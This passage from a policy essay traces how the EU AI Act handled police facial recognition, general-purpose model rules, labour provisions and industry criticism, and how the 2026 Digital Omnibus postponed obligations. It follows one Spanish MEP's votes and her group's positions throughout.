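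The general wording of Article 10 is defensible, because it protects women without ranking sex above disability or ethnic origin, and a provider cannot comply with it while ignoring discrimination against women. Enforcement is a greater weakness. A woman whom the bank rejects can ask it to explain the AI system's role in the decision, but she cannot tell from her own score that the bank accepts 90% of men and 50% of women. Lousada Arochena asks whether the law needs a new concept of algorithmic discrimination. In the bank's case, the existing ban on indirect discrimination would be enough if someone had these figures. Article 77 helps because it lets public bodies that enforce equality law request the documentation of high-risk systems in Annex III. The Act gives them no such power over most other AI systems.

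## The final compromise, her group and the industry critics

In the deal of 8 December 2023, Parliament gave up its ban on live facial recognition by police but won binding rules for general-purpose models. Gálvez voted for the resulting law three months later. Her group had campaigned for more than it got, while business groups thought the law went too far.

### Police use of facial recognition

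The Commission's 2021 proposal would have banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions: searching for victims of crime such as missing children, preventing a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, and finding people suspected of serious crimes. Parliament removed all three. The EPP tried to bring back a version of them in June 2023, but the plenary rejected its amendment, according to *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023). A recital on the technology's benefits for safety failed by 233 votes to 327.

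The European Parliament's record of the debate the day before contains the main arguments. Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch member of the EPP, said police could not wait because 76% of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours. Petar Vitanov had already argued for S&D that people who want to hide from such systems will find a way, and that innocent people will suffer. Patrick Breyer of the Pirate Party Germany, who sat with the Greens, claimed that up to 99% of the people these systems flag are innocent.

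Even an accurate system can produce a high share of false alerts. Suppose 50,000 people pass through a station in a day, and the system wrongly matches one in 1,000 to a missing child or the suspected kidnapper. Police get 50 false alerts, so if the system also finds the kidnapper, 50 of the 51 alerts are wrong. Officers might accept that to save a child, since they can look at each picture before stopping anyone. It is much harder to justify when they are looking for hundreds of suspects, because every passer-by is then more likely to resemble someone on the list.

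The final law restores the three exceptions but adds conditions. Police can look for suspects in 16 kinds of crime, including murder, rape, drug trafficking and environmental crime, if the maximum sentence is at least four years. The Commission's version covered 32 kinds of crime and required a maximum of only three years. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours, and must stop and delete the data if the request is rejected. Police must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. They can use live facial recognition only in countries that pass a law allowing it, so a member state can still keep a complete ban.

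Parliament lost more on recorded footage, which got less attention. *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) describes Parliament's position as a ban with one exception, for prosecuting serious crimes with a judge's permission. The final law allows police to search recorded footage for a person suspected of any crime. They normally need approval, but not when they first identify a suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. If a camera films a man breaking a shop window during a protest, for example, police can run his face through a database without asking a judge. Under Parliament's version, they probably could not have done so even with a judge's permission, because a broken window is unlikely to count as a serious crime.

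The ban on predictive policing also became narrower. It applies only when a prediction that a person will commit a crime is based solely on profiling or personality traits. Parliament did, however, keep its new ban on building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras.

Members disagreed about whether this was good enough. In the debate of 12 March 2024, recorded in the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024), Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, admitted that Parliament had failed to get its ban past the member states, but thought it had secured important legal safeguards. Breyer objected that the Act set out in detail how to introduce a surveillance state. Hahn's assessment seems fairer for live cameras, because the Act allows less than the Commission had proposed, but Breyer's worry is more persuasive for recorded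 footage, which police can use after any event that someone has filmed.

### Rules for general-purpose models

Parliament's 2023 position would have required developers of general-purpose models to reduce risks and to register the models in an EU database before selling them, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The disagreement was one of the hardest points in the last weeks of the trilogues.

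The compromise sets two levels of duties for developers of general-purpose models. All developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose a systemic risk, meaning that their capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and cyberattacks.

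The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of this number is six times the number of parameters (the values that a model adjusts as it learns) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trains on). A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, below the threshold. Doubling the training text raises the total to about 1.2 × 10²⁵, above it.

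The limit is crude, because a well-designed smaller model can be more capable than an inefficient large one. But developers can calculate whether a model will exceed it before training, and the Commission can add models below the limit to the stricter category. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, would have preferred mandatory testing for all large language models and image generators.

Parliament was more successful on the rules for general-purpose AI than on policing. In the March debate, Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, credited it with initiating these rules and argued that the law would not have been effective without them. Gálvez had made a small contribution in 2022 with an amendment that covered companies adapting general-purpose systems to a specific purpose, but not the developers who train the underlying models.

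### Gálvez's vote

The lead committees approved the deal on 13 February 2024 by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*. The full Parliament approved it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024) lists Gálvez among those who voted in favour.

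Gálvez voted on the whole agreement, so her vote does not show that she liked the exceptions for police. Members who wanted a stricter law had good reason to accept this one, because rejecting it would have reopened the negotiations three months before a European election. Some members, including Breyer and Kateřina Konečná of The Left, still voted against it because of facial recognition. Gálvez evidently did not consider the police exceptions, or the weaker rules on AI at work, bad enough to reject the Act.

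Gálvez did not speak in the debate on 12 March or add a written statement to it. Five of the seven colleagues who had co-signed her amendments did. Ibán García del Blanco spoke, and Josianne Cutajar, Robert Hajšel, Miapetra Kumpula-Natri and Carlos Zorrinho filed statements. Cutajar welcomed the Act but wanted further legislation on AI in the workplace, where Gálvez had asked for more than the Act delivered. Gálvez does not seem to have commented publicly on the deal, though she may have done so in a written explanation of her vote or in the Spanish press.

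Estrella Durá's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) credits the Spanish presidency and the Spanish Socialist delegation for the agreement, but this is not evidence of what Gálvez did. The presidency's role was also awkward for the delegation, because Spain's Socialist-led government had to negotiate for member states that wanted police exceptions, while the Spanish Socialists in Parliament belonged to a group that had campaigned against those exceptions.

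### What S&D wanted and what it got

The S&D Group published its demands on the day Parliament adopted its position. *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence* listed a ban on live facial recognition in public places, fundamental rights assessments by companies and authorities that use AI, and rules for systems like ChatGPT. The group also wanted employers to seek an agreement with unions before they introduced AI in the workplace.

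S&D's statement of March 2024, reproduced in EU Reporter's *World's first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence becomes a reality*, was less ambitious about work. S&D celebrated that employers would have to inform workers and unions, but no longer mentioned reaching an agreement. It also no longer listed the ban on live facial recognition among its achievements. Brando Benifei, the group's co-rapporteur, nevertheless claimed that S&D had defended fundamental rights "without making any concessions", which is hard to reconcile with the two statements. He also claimed that deployers would have to assess the effects of AI on fundamental rights, although most private employers do not have to.

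Vitanov was more candid in the March debate. He spoke of stricter safeguards on biometric identification, not a ban, and conceded that the law probably had shortcomings. He blamed them on the Council, which is largely fair, since the governments had insisted on the police exceptions. But Parliament itself wrote the 2023 text on high-risk systems, which exempted some hiring tools.

S&D was not completely united. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records 129 of its members in favour, none against, one abstaining and ten not voting. Maria Grapini, a Romanian, abstained. Mihai Tudose, also Romanian, had expressed reservations about the Act but voted for it.

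### The case from industry

On 30 June 2023, two weeks after Parliament adopted its position, more than 150 executives from companies including Siemens, Renault and Heineken published an open letter against it. They objected mainly to the rules for general-purpose models, which would apply regardless of how anyone used the models. They predicted that compliance costs and liability risks would drive developers and investors out of Europe. They wanted the law to set broad principles and leave the details to a specialised regulator.

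The argument for regulating uses instead of models is weaker than it looks, because it does not account for companies that build on other companies' models. For example, a firm of 20 people that turns a large language model into a tool for ranking job applicants has not seen the training data and cannot change it. If the law regulated only the use, this firm would be responsible for flaws it could not examine or repair. Requiring the model's developer to document it may therefore save small European companies money. The executives had a better case against imposing the same heavy duties on every developer, and the two levels in the final law partly address that objection.

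DigitalEurope, a lobby group for technology companies, concentrated on costs. In November 2023 it and national trade associations warned that a company with 50 employees could spend more than €300,000 on compliance to bring one AI product to market. That is not a typical cost, because much of it would go on setting up a quality management system, a set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. Only providers of high-risk systems need one, many makers of regulated products already have one, and a company can reuse it for its next product.

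Still, €300,000 is €6,000 per employee for a company of 50 and €60 per employee for a company of 5,000. Hahn raised the same problem in the March debate, warning that large technology companies would cope with the bureaucracy more easily than small ones.

Companies also complained about overlapping laws. Software that looks for tumours in scans must comply with both the AI Act and the EU's rules on medical devices. Andreas Schwab, a German member of the EPP, argued in June 2023 that the medical rules were sufficient for such products. The final Act lets a manufacturer combine the paperwork and checks, but someone still has to work out where the two laws differ. The overlap seems to be industry's strongest complaint, because removing a duplicate check saves money without reducing patients' protection. Business groups also considered the high-risk categories too broad, and the exemption in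 Article 6(3) gave them part of what they wanted.

After the December deal, DigitalEurope's director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, complained that companies would now spend money on lawyers instead of AI engineers.

Gálvez has no known reply to these criticisms, but others in her group responded. Vitanov called the Act one of the most lobbied EU laws and was proud that Parliament had resisted the pressure, which does not answer the point about costs. García del Blanco gave a better answer in the March debate, arguing that a company would face one set of rules across 27 countries and know the consequences of breaking them. Benifei accepted that regulation was not enough to make Europe competitive and called for joint investment, shared supercomputers and a more integrated capital market.

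The table compares the three on individual issues, leaving aside Gálvez's vote for the whole Act.

| Issue | Gálvez | S&D | Industry critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police | No documented position | Complete ban in public places | Not a subject of the June 2023 letter |
| Fundamental rights impact assessments | No documented request | Required of companies and authorities that deploy AI | General objection to compliance costs |
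| AI at work | Information for unions and access to documents | Talks with unions aimed at agreement; later, a duty to inform them | Not a subject of the June 2023 letter |
| General-purpose models | Developer's duties for anyone who adapts a system to a specific purpose | Binding rules for systems like ChatGPT | Broad principles, with regulation focused on uses |
| High-risk categories | Hiring and dismissal stay high-risk; no documented position on exemptions | Environment, democracy and the rule of law also protected | Fewer systems in the category |
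| Compliance costs | Voted for a committee opinion that included help for small companies | Public investment alongside regulation | Lighter duties, especially for small companies |
| Overlapping laws | No documented position | Avoid overlap with existing laws | Remove duplicate requirements |

Gálvez and S&D held similar positions on AI at work but made different demands. She wanted unions to see the documents, while the group wanted employers to negotiate with unions. These demands would have worked well together, since a union can negotiate better if it knows how a system works.

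### The Digital Omnibus of 2026

Industry kept pressing for changes after the Act became law. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission proposed a shorter postponement that November as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* dates the agreement with the Council to 7 May 2026 and Parliament's final vote to 16 June.

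The omnibus postponed the obligations for Annex III systems, such as those used in hiring and social benefits, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. It also removed overlapping safety rules for machinery.

A practical reason for the delay was that the technical standards that tell companies how to meet the requirements were late. Without them, a provider cannot be sure what counts as adequate testing or documentation. But the delay disadvantages the people the Act is meant to protect. An employer who starts scoring warehouse workers with AI in January 2027 has no duty under the Act to inform them for another 11 months, although national law may require it. The delay may also have a lasting effect, because it lets more systems reach the market before the obligations begin, and those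 systems are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

Besides making concessions to business, the omnibus banned AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, known as "nudifiers", and AI systems that create images of child sexual abuse. The ban followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which had produced sexualised images of real women at users' request. Gálvez had taken up online violence against women in 2024 as chair of the women's rights committee, but that does not show that she had a part in the ban.

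Parliament had adopted its negotiating position in March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to its press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final text passed by only 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, most of them from groups to the right of the EPP. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* lists 114 S&D votes in favour, 4 against and 11 abstentions, with 7 members not voting. These totals do not show how Gálvez voted. A member who cared about both workers' rights and violence against women could reasonably have supported or opposed the text, because it delayed the rules on AI at work and banned nudifiers.
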